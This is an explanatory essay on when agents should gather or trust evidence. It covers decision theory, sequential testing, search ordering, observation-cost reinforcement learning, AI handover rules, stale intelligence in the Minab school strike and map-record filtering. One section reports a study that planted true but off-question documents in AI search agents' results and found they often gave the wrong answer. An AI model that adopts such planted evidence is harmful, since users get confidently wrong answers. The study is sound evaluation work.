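True evidence can also mislead in a predictable way. In Pettigrew's example, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner says "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. An agent that updates only on the content of the answer becomes 50% confident of teal whichever answer it hears. It then accepts a gamble that gains 3 units if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise, even though it can calculate beforehand that always accepting loses a third of a unit on average.

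The agent can avoid this by updating on the fact that the owner gave that answer. If it knows how the owner answers, it can infer from "teal or ochre" that the handkerchief is ochre, and decline the gamble. It accepts only after hearing "rose or teal", so it now gains a third of a unit on average.

This remedy works only if the agent knows exactly what evidence it has received. Ahmed and Salow use an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson in which the agent lacks this knowledge. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. Somebody who looks can narrow its position to three neighbouring directions, with the true one in the middle. If the hand is at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so they become two-thirds confident that the position is even, when it is odd. The same happens at every position, so looking always makes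 the wrong answer seem more probable.

Suppose bets on "odd" and "even" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if they win. Before the agent looks, each bet has a 50% chance of winning and loses 10 cents on average, so the agent buys neither. After the agent looks, the bet on the wrong answer seems to have a 67% chance of winning, so the agent buys it and is certain to lose 60 cents. This happens even though all of its evidence is true, because the things it might learn overlap instead of forming a partition. For example, "51, 52 or 53" and "52, 53 or 54" are both true when the hand is at 52.

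The agent learns "52, 53 or 54" only when the hand is at 53, so it could conclude that the hand is at 53 if it knew that this was exactly what it had learned. But its eyesight isn't good enough to rule out that it learned "51, 52 or 53" instead. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent could update on which evidence it received.

Another objection is that a real glance would leave people most confident of the middle position. Ahmed and Salow accept that looking would be harmless to someone who was 80% confident of the true position. But if the viewer gives each neighbouring position a probability above 25%, looking still does harm at some price of the bets. Those probabilities would suit a person whose guesses are right one time in three and never off by more than one position. Ahmed and Salow don't claim that anyone's eyesight works like this, but they argue that a supposedly obvious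 principle shouldn't depend on eyesight working differently.

The problem extends beyond clocks. In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das starts from two widely held views: that a person's evidence can include facts about the external world, and that rationality requires updating by Bayes' rule. Das argues that, given some plausible assumptions, these views allow for rational but biased inquiries, in which free information can be harmful. An inquiry is biased if the agent knows in advance that its confidence in some claim will rise whatever it finds, as with teal in the handkerchief example.

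Whether the evidence does harm also depends on the decision. If the bets were on which half of the clock face the hand is in, a look would always lead the agent to the winning bet. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) examines when an agent should defer to someone else's opinions, including those of experts who are unsure of their own reliability. Its condition, *Total Trust*, also settles when an agent should prefer to decide with its own later opinions, whatever the decision. The condition requires that, for any quantity and any threshold, the agent's present estimate of the quantity be at least the threshold, on the supposition that its later estimate will be. The clock fails this test because, if the agent supposes that it will be two-thirds confident of "odd" after looking, it can now be certain that the position is even.

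An agent can pass the test without knowing exactly what its evidence is. For example, a person might always be able to tell when they are awake, but learn nothing either way while dreaming. The two possible pieces of evidence overlap, but Pettigrew shows that free evidence of this kind never lowers expected utility. Dorst argues in *Evidence* that people should sometimes be uncertain about what their evidence supports, but should still treat it as a guide.

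### When looking changes the situation

The remaining premises concern the effects of checking. Some measurements damage the thing they measure, and the agent can subtract that damage from the value of checking. It is easier to overlook how other people react to the check.

Suppose a forest has a 10% chance of a beetle infestation that would cost its owner 100,000 euros. An insurer offers cover for 12,000, and the owner wants it because an uninsured loss would mean bankruptcy. A free test would show whether the beetles have arrived, though too late to stop them. If the insurer finds out that the owner has taken the test, it will expect the owner to buy cover only after bad news, so it will withdraw the offer. The owner then bears the whole risk and would have been better off refusing the test. A secret test would have helped, because the owner could have bought cover if the forest was infested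 and saved the 12,000 if it wasn't.

Good's theorem compares choosing with and without information when everything else is the same. Here, the owner who takes the test loses the option of cover, so the test isn't free if that loss is counted. Such cases therefore don't show that the theorem applies only to single decision-makers, though game theorists often draw that conclusion.

A prediction can make it harmful to look at free information, even if nobody reacts to the looking. Schwarz describes a psychologist who has predicted which of two boxes a person would take if no evidence favoured either, and has put a dollar in that box. Someone who saw where the dollar went offers the person a note naming the box, which is 90% likely to be right. If the psychologist's predictions are almost always correct, the person is almost certain to get the dollar by leaving the note unread, but has only a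 90% chance after reading and following it.

Reading the note breaks the link between the person's choice and the prediction, though it doesn't move the dollar. Good's proof assumes that the probability of each state is the same whatever the agent chooses, but here the choice is evidence of where the dollar is. According to Pettigrew, the theorem also fails in *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent judges an action by what the world is probably like if it takes that action.

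### When only cost can justify not looking

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that holds in both the lottery and clock cases. Under this principle, *Conditionality*, a rational agent makes its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. Suppose the agent can bet on heads or on tails, and the question is whether it will rain tomorrow. The agent has four possible policies, such as "heads if it rains, tails if it doesn't". Two of them ignore the rain and are the same as the original bets, so the best policy is at least as good as the best bet. This argument assumes only that the agent ranks its options consistently. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer, because it could program a computer to place the bet based on whether it rains.

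Looking first is one way to carry out such a policy, but it works only under three conditions. First, the observation must answer a definite question, so that the agent knows which result it received. Second, the agent must then do what it would have planned for that result. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule does this automatically, while the cautious lottery player would have to commit in advance. Third, looking must not change the options, the stakes or the probabilities, except in ways the agent has counted as costs. If all three conditions hold, only the cost of looking can justify not looking.

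The forest agent can meet these conditions, because it can tell a flag from no flag and it minimises its expected loss. But the theorem guarantees only that the agent will not expect to do worse according to its own probabilities. Suppose the agent sends a free drone over flagged parcels and believes that the drone misses 10% of cleared ones. It expects its average loss to fall from 1,440 euros to 784 euros. If the drone really misses 30%, following its reports raises the average loss to 2,064 euros.

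## Checking in sequence and knowing when to stop

An agent that can make several checks also has to choose their order, and it can wait for one result before deciding on the next. The value of each check on its own is a poor guide to what to check next, because it leaves out what the agent could do afterwards.

Suppose a drone pass over a parcel costs 50 euros, and the drone is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the satellite's. For a flagged parcel, the pass gains 606 euros after its cost if the agent simply follows the report, while a visit gains 1,040. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore orders the visit, for a total cost of 400 euros. But it could send the drone first, refuse payment if the drone reports clearing, and send the inspector only if it doesn't:

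expected cost = 50 + 0.388 × 400 + 0.036 × 4,000 = 50 + 155 + 144 ≈ 349 euros

The drone shows intact forest in 38.8% of cases, and each leads to a visit. In another 3.6%, the parcel is intact but the drone repeats the satellite's mistake, so the agent wrongly refuses payment.

| Plan for a flagged parcel | Cost of checks | Loss from wrong decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse without checking | 0 | 1,440 | 1,440 |
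| Send the drone and follow its report | 50 | 784 | 834 |
| Send the inspector | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Send the drone, then the inspector if it reports intact forest | 205 | 144 | 349 |

The combination works because a report of clearing raises the probability of clearing from 64% to 94%, and above 90% a visit is no longer worth its cost. A drone with 80% accuracy would raise the probability only to 88%. A visit would then be worth its cost after either report, so the money spent on the drone pass would be wasted.

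Looking one step ahead is even more misleading for an unflagged parcel. Neither a drone pass nor a visit is worth its cost on its own, so an agent that values them separately buys neither and loses 229 euros on average. If it instead sends a drone first, and an inspector only when the drone reports clearing (11.8% of parcels), it spends about 97 euros on checks and loses 23 on clearing that the drone missed. The total of 120 euros is about half the loss from not checking.

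To find the best plan, the agent has to value each check by the best it could do next, including further checks. Let V(p) be the lowest expected cost from now on if the probability of clearing is p. Then

V(p) = min { 10,000p, 4,000(1 − p), 400, 50 + Σᵣ P(r) V(pᵣ) }

The four terms are the costs of paying, refusing, visiting and flying the drone, and pᵣ is the probability of clearing after report r. A one-step calculation replaces V(pᵣ) with the loss from paying or refusing immediately. Solving for V itself, usually by working backwards from the last possible check, is called *dynamic programming*.

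### Sampling until the evidence is strong enough

The formula allows repeated drone flights, so the agent needs to know when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald worked on this problem in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945). In his plan, the investigator first decides how much risk of each error to accept, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose.

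Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* tracks how many times more probable the reports are if the parcel is cleared than if it is intact. With the 90% drone, each report of clearing multiplies this ratio by 9, and each report of intact forest divides it by 9. The agent keeps sampling while the ratio is between two bounds and decides once it crosses either bound. If α is the acceptable chance of calling an intact parcel cleared, and β is the acceptable chance of calling a cleared parcel intact, the bounds are approximately (1 − β) / α and β / (1 − α).

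For a 1% risk of each error, the bounds are 99 and 1/99, so the agent stops when one kind of report outnumbers the other by three. It then gets about 0.14% of parcels wrong and makes 3.7 passes on average. An agent that fixed the number of passes in advance and followed the majority would need nine passes to be as accurate. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, among all tests with the same error rates, the sequential test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever of the two possibilities is true.

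The forest agent can set its bounds from its costs instead. If it can repeat the 50-euro pass over a flagged parcel, its best plan is to refuse once reports of clearing outnumber reports of intact forest by two, and to pay once reports of intact forest lead by three. This costs about 172 euros on average, less than half the price of a visit. After a first report of clearing, continuing with the plan lowers the expected cost from 235 euros to 99. A calculation that considers only one more pass would miss this saving. The second pass would appear worthless because the agent, if it had to decide then, would refuse whatever the pass showed.

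These figures depend on each pass making its errors independently. If every pass over a parcel just repeated the first report, the agent would still expect a cost of 172 euros, but the real average would be about 903, because the extra passes would make the agent more confident without giving it any new evidence.

The test also assumes that there are only two possibilities, that the agent knows how probable each report is under both, that every observation costs the same, and that the agent can keep observing indefinitely. If there is a deadline, or a better but more expensive check is available, the agent needs to calculate V in full.

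### Choosing what to inspect first

Wald's test repeats one kind of check on one question. An agent comparing several options, such as suppliers or possible fixes for a bug, has to decide which to look into first. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) models this as Pandora's problem. Pandora faces closed boxes with unknown rewards. She knows the probabilities of the rewards in each box and can pay to open any of them, but she keeps only the best reward she finds.

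Weitzman assigns each box a *reservation price* z. This is the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box with that reward to fall back on. If opening takes no time, z solves

c = Σₓ P(x) max(x − z, 0)

where c is the cost of opening the box and x a possible reward. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. She can calculate each price without considering the other boxes.

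The box with the highest expected gain isn't always the best one to open first. In Weitzman's example, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to research, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At 10% interest per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But starting with omega has a slightly higher expected value, 56.3 against 55.9, because the company can stop if omega succeeds and research alpha if it fails. The reservation prices, about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha, also put omega first.

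If every success is worth the same, the rule simplifies to trying the option with the highest chance of success per euro first. Suppose the agent needs a land record. One archive charges 100 euros for a search and has a 50% chance of holding the record, and another charges 30 euros and has a 20% chance. Starting with the cheaper archive costs 30 + 0.8 × 100 = 110 euros on average, and starting with the other costs 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 115.

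Pandora's rule requires that the boxes are independent, that opening one reveals everything in it, and that Pandora can return to earlier finds. Weitzman warns that the rule "does not readily generalize". The rule doesn't fit the forest example, because the drone and the inspector examine the same parcel and the agent can act without checking. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) studies the case where Pandora may take a box unopened. The best order for two boxes can then depend on what she finds in a third, so no fixed ranking is always optimal. She can still get at least half of the best possible payoff by either following Weitzman's rule or taking the box with the highest expected value without opening any, whichever is better.

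*A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) points to another important case that the original model leaves out, in which the payoff depends on all the prizes found, not just the one kept. An agent that pools evidence from several sources faces this case. Inspection in stages is easier to handle. *Nested search* (2026) extends the model to boxes that reveal their contents gradually, and the agent can still find the best order by giving each option a single number and ranking the options by it.

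### When the best plan is too hard to compute

An agent with one drone and one inspector can compare all its plans, but this quickly becomes impossible when there are many different checks. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) studies which observations to make when each uses resources, such as which temperature sensors in a building to switch on. It distinguishes choosing a whole set in advance from following a *conditional plan*, in which each choice depends on earlier results.

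They found efficient methods for choosing the best observations in chains, where each quantity depends directly only on its neighbours, like one sensor's readings through the day. The problem is much harder for *polytrees*, networks with at most one path between any two quantities. Choosing the best set of observations there is NP^PP-complete, a class that computer scientists believe is much harder than NP-complete problems.

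Krause and Guestrin prove that even calculating the value of a given set of checks is #P-complete, which means as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. This holds even when the signals are independent once the underlying fact is known, as in the forest example, where twenty yes-or-no signals about a parcel could produce more than a million combinations of results. Many systems therefore choose one observation at a time, picking the most valuable next one, but Krause and Guestrin note that this shortcut has no performance guarantee in general. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out good plans for particular problems.

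### Measuring as an action

In many tasks the agent's actions change the situation, so a measurement goes out of date. The standard model of such tasks is a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state and action. The agent normally sees the new state without having to check. In a *partially observable* process, it gets only imperfect signals of the state, so it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state.

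To make measuring a choice, one can let the agent pick a pair (a, m) at each step. The action a affects the world, and m is 1 if the agent pays c to see the next state and 0 if it doesn't. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) − c mₜ)

where R is the reward and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps.

Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, trained agents to choose such pairs by trial and error. Their algorithm, AMRL-Q, estimates the long-run return of each pair in each state, and starts with a small bonus for measuring. It also learns to predict the next state and relies on those predictions when it doesn't measure. In four simple simulated tasks, after subtracting a penalty for each measurement, it earned more reward than two standard algorithms that had to measure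 at every step.

However, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) show in *Act-Then-Measure* that AMRL-Q always eventually stops measuring. It updates its estimates for measuring and not measuring with the same reward and next state, but subtracts the measurement cost only from the estimate for measuring, so not measuring always ends up with the higher estimate. This does no harm if the agent can predict the world exactly, but it does if chance keeps moving the agent somewhere unexpected.

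Krale and colleagues work with *action-contingent noiselessly observable* processes, in which the agent can observe the state only by measuring, which reveals it exactly and doesn't affect the world. Under their Act-Then-Measure heuristic, the agent first picks an action as if it will know the exact state from the next step onwards. It then measures if knowing the exact state would improve its next action by at least c on average. This average improvement is again the value of perfect information, now calculated at every step.

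The heuristic fails when it leads the agent into a situation that requires constant measuring. Suppose the forest programme can enrol parcels under clear skies, where satellite images are enough, or parcels under permanent cloud, which earn 10 euros more a year but need a 400-euro visit every year. The heuristic picks the cloudy parcels because it chooses actions without counting the cost of future checks. Krale and colleagues prove that the loss can reach but never exceed the cost of measuring at every step.

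They tested the heuristic on a simulated frozen lake, where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. When each move had a 50% chance of carrying the agent two squares instead of one, two versions of their algorithm earned 0.75 and 0.65 after penalties for measuring. AMRL-Q earned 0.41, and a slower method based on general planning earned 0.40. Every method did perfectly when there was no randomness and failed on fully slippery ice. These results are averages over only five runs on a small grid.

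Larger neural networks can learn to measure selectively too. In *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2021) found that standard algorithms could learn good policies with up to 50% fewer measurements. In a moon-landing simulation, the agent measured at every step at first, then at every other step, and stopped measuring when it was close to the ground.

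### When the agent must pay to see its reward

An agent may know its situation but not how well it is doing, for example when a company has to pay people to judge the agent's answers. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that receive a reward at every step but see it only if they pay. It begins with a *bandit* problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards.

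The best strategy there is to look for a number of steps and then stop for good. If the agent skips a look, it knows no more at the next step and has less time to use what a later look would reveal, so looking can't have become more valuable. A calculation that values only the next look stops too early, because seeing one more reward rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues estimate how many looks it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. The agent keeps looking if those looks would cost less than a set multiple of what it expects to lose by committing now. In their tests, this rule never beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across different costs per look.

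Checks on the state don't necessarily become rarer in this way. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, point out that an agent eventually learns an action's average reward but can never learn to predict a random change. So the forest agent could stop making visits meant to establish the satellite's error rates, but it would still need visits to find out which parcels have been cleared this year.

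Gao and colleagues also account for the harm a measurement can do later. They split its benefit into an immediate effect, which is never negative because the agent can act on better information, and a delayed effect, which can be negative. Their example is a health app that sends walking suggestions and can ask users how committed they are to being active. Too many questions make users less engaged, so later suggestions work less well.

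The researchers simulated this app in 42 environments built from data on real participants. When questions did no harm, always asking worked best, and their algorithm, which learns when to ask, came close. When questions did harm, the algorithm worked best in some settings, but never asking worked best in others, notably where users' commitment hardly affected which suggestions to send. The agent has to ask questions to discover the harm, so learning about it also does harm.

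### How often robots need to look

Most robots receive sensor readings continuously, whether or not they need them. In *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*, Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025) measured the value of these readings in seven simulated tasks, including catching a ball in a cup, threading a needle and pushing a T-shaped block into place. Their trained controllers plan several actions at a time, so they can continue for a while without new readings. They let a controller see the exact state, withheld readings for up to 100 steps, and then restored them. The value of the missing readings is the reward lost compared with uninterrupted sensing.

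Most controllers did as well with one reading every five steps. In the three tabletop tasks (threading, placing a nut on a peg and loading a coffee pod), performance barely fell when the robot took only one reading, at the start. In other situations, the performance loss grew steadily over time, often during repeated contact with an object, or jumped at a critical moment. In one cup-catching run, a reading at step 20 determined whether the ball would land in the cup, and later readings did not help.

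Well-trained controllers also depended less on sensing than beginners, presumably because they could better predict the results of their actions. An agent that can perfectly predict a world with fixed rules never needs to look again after the start. In a simpler grid world, errors in the agent's model and random moves each made sensing more valuable.

The main robot tasks had no randomness, and the simulated sensors were instant and exact, so the study probably understates how often a real robot needs to look. The study also used controllers trained with constant sensing, and controllers trained to work with fewer readings might cope better.

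### Handing over partway through a task

The same stopping problem arises when a weaker AI agent can pass its task to a stronger one. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, the weaker agent estimates its chance of success as it writes an answer, using signals such as how uncertain it is about each next *token* (a word or part of a word). It can hand over the task at any point before it finishes.

Let b be the junior's probability of answering correctly and s the senior's. A wrong answer costs w, a handover costs c, and each of the n steps left costs k. If the only alternative is to finish the answer, the junior should hand over when

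b < s − c / w + nk / w

If the senior is always right and no steps remain, this reduces to the referral rule b < 1 − c / w. The last term in the full rule makes an early handover more attractive, because it skips the remaining steps.

But the formula doesn't account for the option to write a little more before deciding. In the paper's simulation, the junior starts with a 60% chance of success and the formula sets the first threshold at 82.8%, so the junior hands over 62% of tasks after a single token. The best plan, found by dynamic programming, keeps the threshold between 2% and 8% for most of the answer and raises it to 75% at the end. Waiting helps because another token takes little compute in the simulation and often shows whether the answer is going well. The best plan reached 96.0% accuracy and handed over 40% of tasks, compared with 93.4% and 68% for the formula. The simulated senior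 was equally reliable on easy and hard tasks, which makes both results look better than they should.

The paper also proves a limit on the cost of poor self-assessment. Let b be the probability that the signals so far really justify, and b̂ the junior's estimate of it. For a single decision at the formula's threshold,

expected excess cost ≤ w × E|b̂ − b|

The junior chooses wrongly only if b and b̂ fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The two options cost the same when b is at the threshold, and the difference between them grows by w for each unit that b moves away. A wrong choice therefore adds at most w times the gap between b̂ and b. If that gap averages five percentage points, the added cost averages at most 5% of w, the cost of a wrong answer. If the junior uses any other threshold, the bound needs an extra term, because a tiny misjudgement can then lead to a much worse option.

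The paper concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. Its simulation only partly supports this. When 30% of failing answers produced the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior requested help less often. But the decision rule also mattered when the junior's probabilities were exactly right. In that case, the combined loss from computing and errors was 0.195 units per task with the one-step formula and 0.151 with the best plan.

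A small test with real models used a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model as the junior and a 7-billion-parameter one as the senior, on 257 programming tasks. Alone, the junior solved 62.3% of the tasks and the senior solved 80.9%. When the two worked together, the junior handed over a task whenever its estimated chance of success fell below 50%. It handed over 37% of tasks, on average after writing 29% of its answer. The pair solved 74.7% while generating slightly fewer tokens than the junior alone. When the junior instead finished every answer before deciding, the pair's accuracy was about the same, but it took 41% more tokens than the junior alone.

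This is encouraging, but the test used a constant threshold, so it doesn't show whether the more complex plan would help real models. The token counts also understate the computing used, because each token from the larger model takes more of it. And the smaller model's estimate was hardly better than chance at the start of an answer and became most informative at the end, so the early handovers, which saved the most work, were based on the least reliable estimates.

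## How a signal can be wrong without showing it

An agent stops checking when it judges that its signals are enough. So far, it has based that judgement on error rates, such as the satellite's 80% sensitivity. But an error rate describes many cases, and the agent has to act on a single case. When the satellite misses a cleared parcel, the agent sees no flag, just as when the forest is intact.

### Three meanings of "enough"

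Statisticians call a summary *sufficient* if the agent would learn nothing more about the fact of interest from the details it leaves out. Suppose a drone passes over a parcel ten times, with the same accuracy each time and independent errors. If seven passes report clearing, it doesn't matter which seven, so the count is sufficient. Formally, a summary T of the data X is sufficient for a state s if P(s | X) = P(s | T) for every prior. The count would no longer be sufficient if the lens fogged up during the flight, because the agent should then give the early reports more weight. Even a sufficient summary is poor evidence if the data behind it are poor.

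In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out how to compare one signal with another. One signal is a *garbling* of another if a random process with no access to the truth could turn the second signal's results into the first's. For example, if a clerk copies out the drone's reports and gets 5% of them wrong at random, the copy is a garbling of the originals. Blackwell proved that one signal is worth at least as much as another in every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. So if the original reports and the clerk's copy have the same price, an agent can choose the originals without calculating anything.

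Most pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. A satellite flag multiplies the odds of clearing by 16 (0.8 / 0.05), while a drone report of clearing multiplies them by 9. But a drone report of intact forest divides the odds by 9, while the absence of a satellite flag divides them by 4.75. Which signal is better depends on the costs. If the agent could use only one of them and had no inspectors, it would lose an average of 380 euros per parcel with the satellite and 460 with the drone. If a wrongful payment cost 30,000 euros instead of 10,000, the drone would be better, with an average loss of 660 euros per parcel compared with 780 for the satellite.

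In practice, a signal is "enough" for an agent when no further check, or sequence of checks, would improve the decision by more than it costs. This depends on the stakes and on what else the agent could do. For example, when there is no flag, the agent should pay without checking if a visit is the only check available, but if it can send a drone for 50 euros, it should do that first.

### Would the signal look different if the claim were false?

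How strongly a signal supports a claim depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the signal's probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Wald's test tracks this ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the signal is no evidence either way, however clear it looks. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75 for the claim that a forest is standing. This is an average over all parcels, but for a parcel under cloud at every satellite pass, the ratio is 1, because the agent would see no flag whether or not the forest was standing.

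Signals go wrong for different reasons, so a test that exposes one kind of error can miss another. *Random noise* is the easiest to find, because repeated readings of the same thing differ. The agent can reduce it by averaging, and four independent readings halve the typical error. Repeating the call would also have exposed the altered tool outputs in Kraishan's experiment, because the fault occurred only once per task.

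Repetition doesn't reveal a *constant bias*, because every reading is off in the same way. If a mapping tool returns acres and the agent expects hectares, every area will be about two and a half times too large, and a second call will return the same wrong figure. The agent can test for this by measuring something it already knows, such as a parcel with a surveyed area. It needs at least two known parcels of different sizes to tell a wrong unit from a fixed amount added to every result. Once the agent knows the bias, it can correct for it without losing information, but until then the bias does harm however precise the readings are.

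### Signals that were right once

A stale signal was correct when recorded, but the fact has since changed. To test for this, the agent needs to know how often such facts change and when the observation was made, which can be long before the agent retrieved it. Suppose owners clear 10% of the remaining forest parcels each year, and the agent has a perfect image of an intact parcel. If the image is a month old, the chance that the parcel has since been cleared is under 1%, and a visit is worth about 87 euros. If the image is three years old, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and a visit is worth 2,710 euros. A visit starts to pay for itself when the image is between four and five months old.

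If a source gives no dates, the agent can look up something in it known to have changed recently. An outdated answer shows that the source is out of date on that point, but a current one doesn't prove that the rest is up to date.

Outdated information reportedly contributed to the deaths of schoolchildren in the war in Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults among the dead, according to a CNN article in Egypt Independent, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the number of children at an estimated 120. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the school had been fenced off from a neighbouring military base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink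 walls. Yet the building still had a military label when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed it to the command in charge of the war, according to people who knew the investigation's preliminary findings. The label would have been the same if the building had never become a school.

Later reports describe missed chances to correct it. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press coverage from September, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff had expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines battlefield intelligence, to flag outdated or inconsistent information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials had ignored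 repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. The September coverage lists over-reliance on AI among the investigators' findings, but Palantir replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in that data. In March, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had blamed people. Most of these accounts come from unnamed officials, and by mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not published a report that could be used to check them. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed that the report had been nearly finished for months but the Pentagon would not release it until after 3 November at the earliest.

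### Facts a signal cannot show

A signal lacks *coverage* if it could not have registered the fact in question. An agent may then mistake the absence of a signal for evidence that nothing happened. If cloud hid a parcel throughout the season, the probability that it was cleared is still the original 10%, not the 2.3% that applies to other parcels without a flag. A visit is then worth 1,000 euros instead of 229. The agent can test for this by asking, before it looks at the result, what result it would expect if the claim were false. It should also record "not observed" separately from "no flag".

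A sensor cannot detect some facts even in perfect weather. For example, a satellite image often cannot show whether a building is a school or an office. Li (2026), in *GeoArbiter*, studied language models that answer questions about satellite images and can also read records from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. The records can supply a building's function, but they can also be wrong about visible features, such as whether there is a runway. Li therefore sorts the records by whether an image could in principle confirm or refute them. GeoArbiter gives the model records about function and identity, such as shops and offices. It withholds records about physical structure, such as roads, buildings and runways, so that the model has to rely on the image for those. The model receives only 11% of the records.

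Li tested three open models in two ways. For each of 28,087 images, the models had to pick the site's main function from four options. In the other test, Li took images where a feature, such as a helipad, was visibly absent, added a false record of that feature, and asked the models whether the feature was there. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test and information given | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | LLaVA-OneVision |
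|---|---|---|---|
| Function of site: image only | 62.8 | 59.0 | 70.5 |
| Function of site: image and all records | 79.3 | 76.2 | 82.6 |
| Function of site: image and GeoArbiter's selection | 76.8 | 73.6 | 81.0 |
| Absent feature: image only | 88.8 | 75.8 | 87.8 |
| Absent feature: image and all records, one of them false | 72.0 | 62.3 | 36.8 |
| Absent feature: image and GeoArbiter's selection | 93.3 | 90.5 | 91.3 |

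The selection kept about 85% of the benefit of the records and removed most of the danger. Li also tried leaving all the records in and instructing the models when to trust the image, but none of six wordings restored their image-only performance. To follow such an instruction, a model has to identify which kind of fact is in dispute and then disregard a definite statement in its input, whereas with GeoArbiter the model never receives that statement.

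The sorting is crude in places. OpenStreetMap files car parks under "amenity", so false records of car parks passed the filter and misled the models in 83% to 92% of cases. A particular model may also have trouble detecting something that an image could show in principle. With the image alone, the three models missed 30% to 39% of the features that were there.

GeoArbiter also cannot tell whether the records it passes on are right. It picks the source that could settle the question and then accepts that source's records. If the map lists a school as a military site, GeoArbiter passes on the wrong record, because "military" is one of the categories it keeps. The Minab images show that structure and function are not sharply separate, since a painted sports field is a visible clue to a building's function. An agent that reads a function from a map should still look for visible signs that contradict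 it.

### True evidence about a different question

Evidence can be accurate, current and detailed but concern something slightly different from what the agent needs to know. In the forest example, the satellite classifier detects tree cover, while the contract requires the original forest to be standing. If the owner has felled the forest and planted oil palms, a report of dense tree cover is true but doesn't show whether the contract has been met.

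In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested AI search agents with evidence of this kind. They rewrote questions from existing benchmarks so that the answers changed, then added documents to the agents' search results that correctly answered the rewritten questions. For example, an agent asked which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture might find a true statement about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. That statement would be true whichever film had officially won, so it doesn't support an answer to the original question.

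Across three models and four benchmarks, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. The agent Tongyi DeepResearch had the largest drop, from 69.3% to 52.0% on one benchmark, where it gave the answer to the neighbouring question in 27% of its runs. Documents had more influence when they appeared late in the search, perhaps because the agent was then ready to answer. An agent can also notice the mismatch and still answer wrongly. In one case, Tongyi was looking for a compound's identification number and recognised that a planted figure was a molecular weight. It then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong number.

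But documents about a related question can also help. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3% on one benchmark, and in at least one case it used the answer to the related question as a clue. An agent that discarded all such documents would lose this benefit.

A better test is to write down the exact question, including the date, place, unit and entity, and then the question each piece of evidence answers. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini an instruction along these lines. The model adopted the neighbouring answer in 14.3% of runs instead of 20.7%, but its accuracy with the planted documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%. The instruction helps, but the agent still has to judge for itself whether two questions are the same. Because the researchers added the documents to the search results themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often such pages would reach an agent on the open web.

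### When several signals agree

Two signals that agree are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that they would have disagreed if the claim were false. Agents often overlook this and treat agreement between sources as confirmation.

After a satellite flag, a drone that is right 90% of the time is worth 656 euros if its errors are independent of the satellite's. The same drone is worth nothing if it is wrong exactly when the satellite is, perhaps because both use the same classification software. It would then report clearing on all 125 flagged parcels, including the 45 intact ones, so the probability of clearing would stay at 64% after every report and the agent would refuse every time.

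Partial overlap is more common and harder to notice. Suppose the drone's result copies the satellite's on a random half of the flagged parcels and is independent on the rest. The drone's value then falls by half, to 328 euros. A drone that is right only 88% of the time, but whose results are always independent of the satellite's, would be worth 499 euros.

Overlap between signals also makes the agent too confident. If it assumes the signals are independent, it concludes from a drone report of clearing that the probability of clearing is 94%, and it refuses payment without a visit. With the half-copying drone, the probability is about 75%, and a visit would be worth 983 euros.

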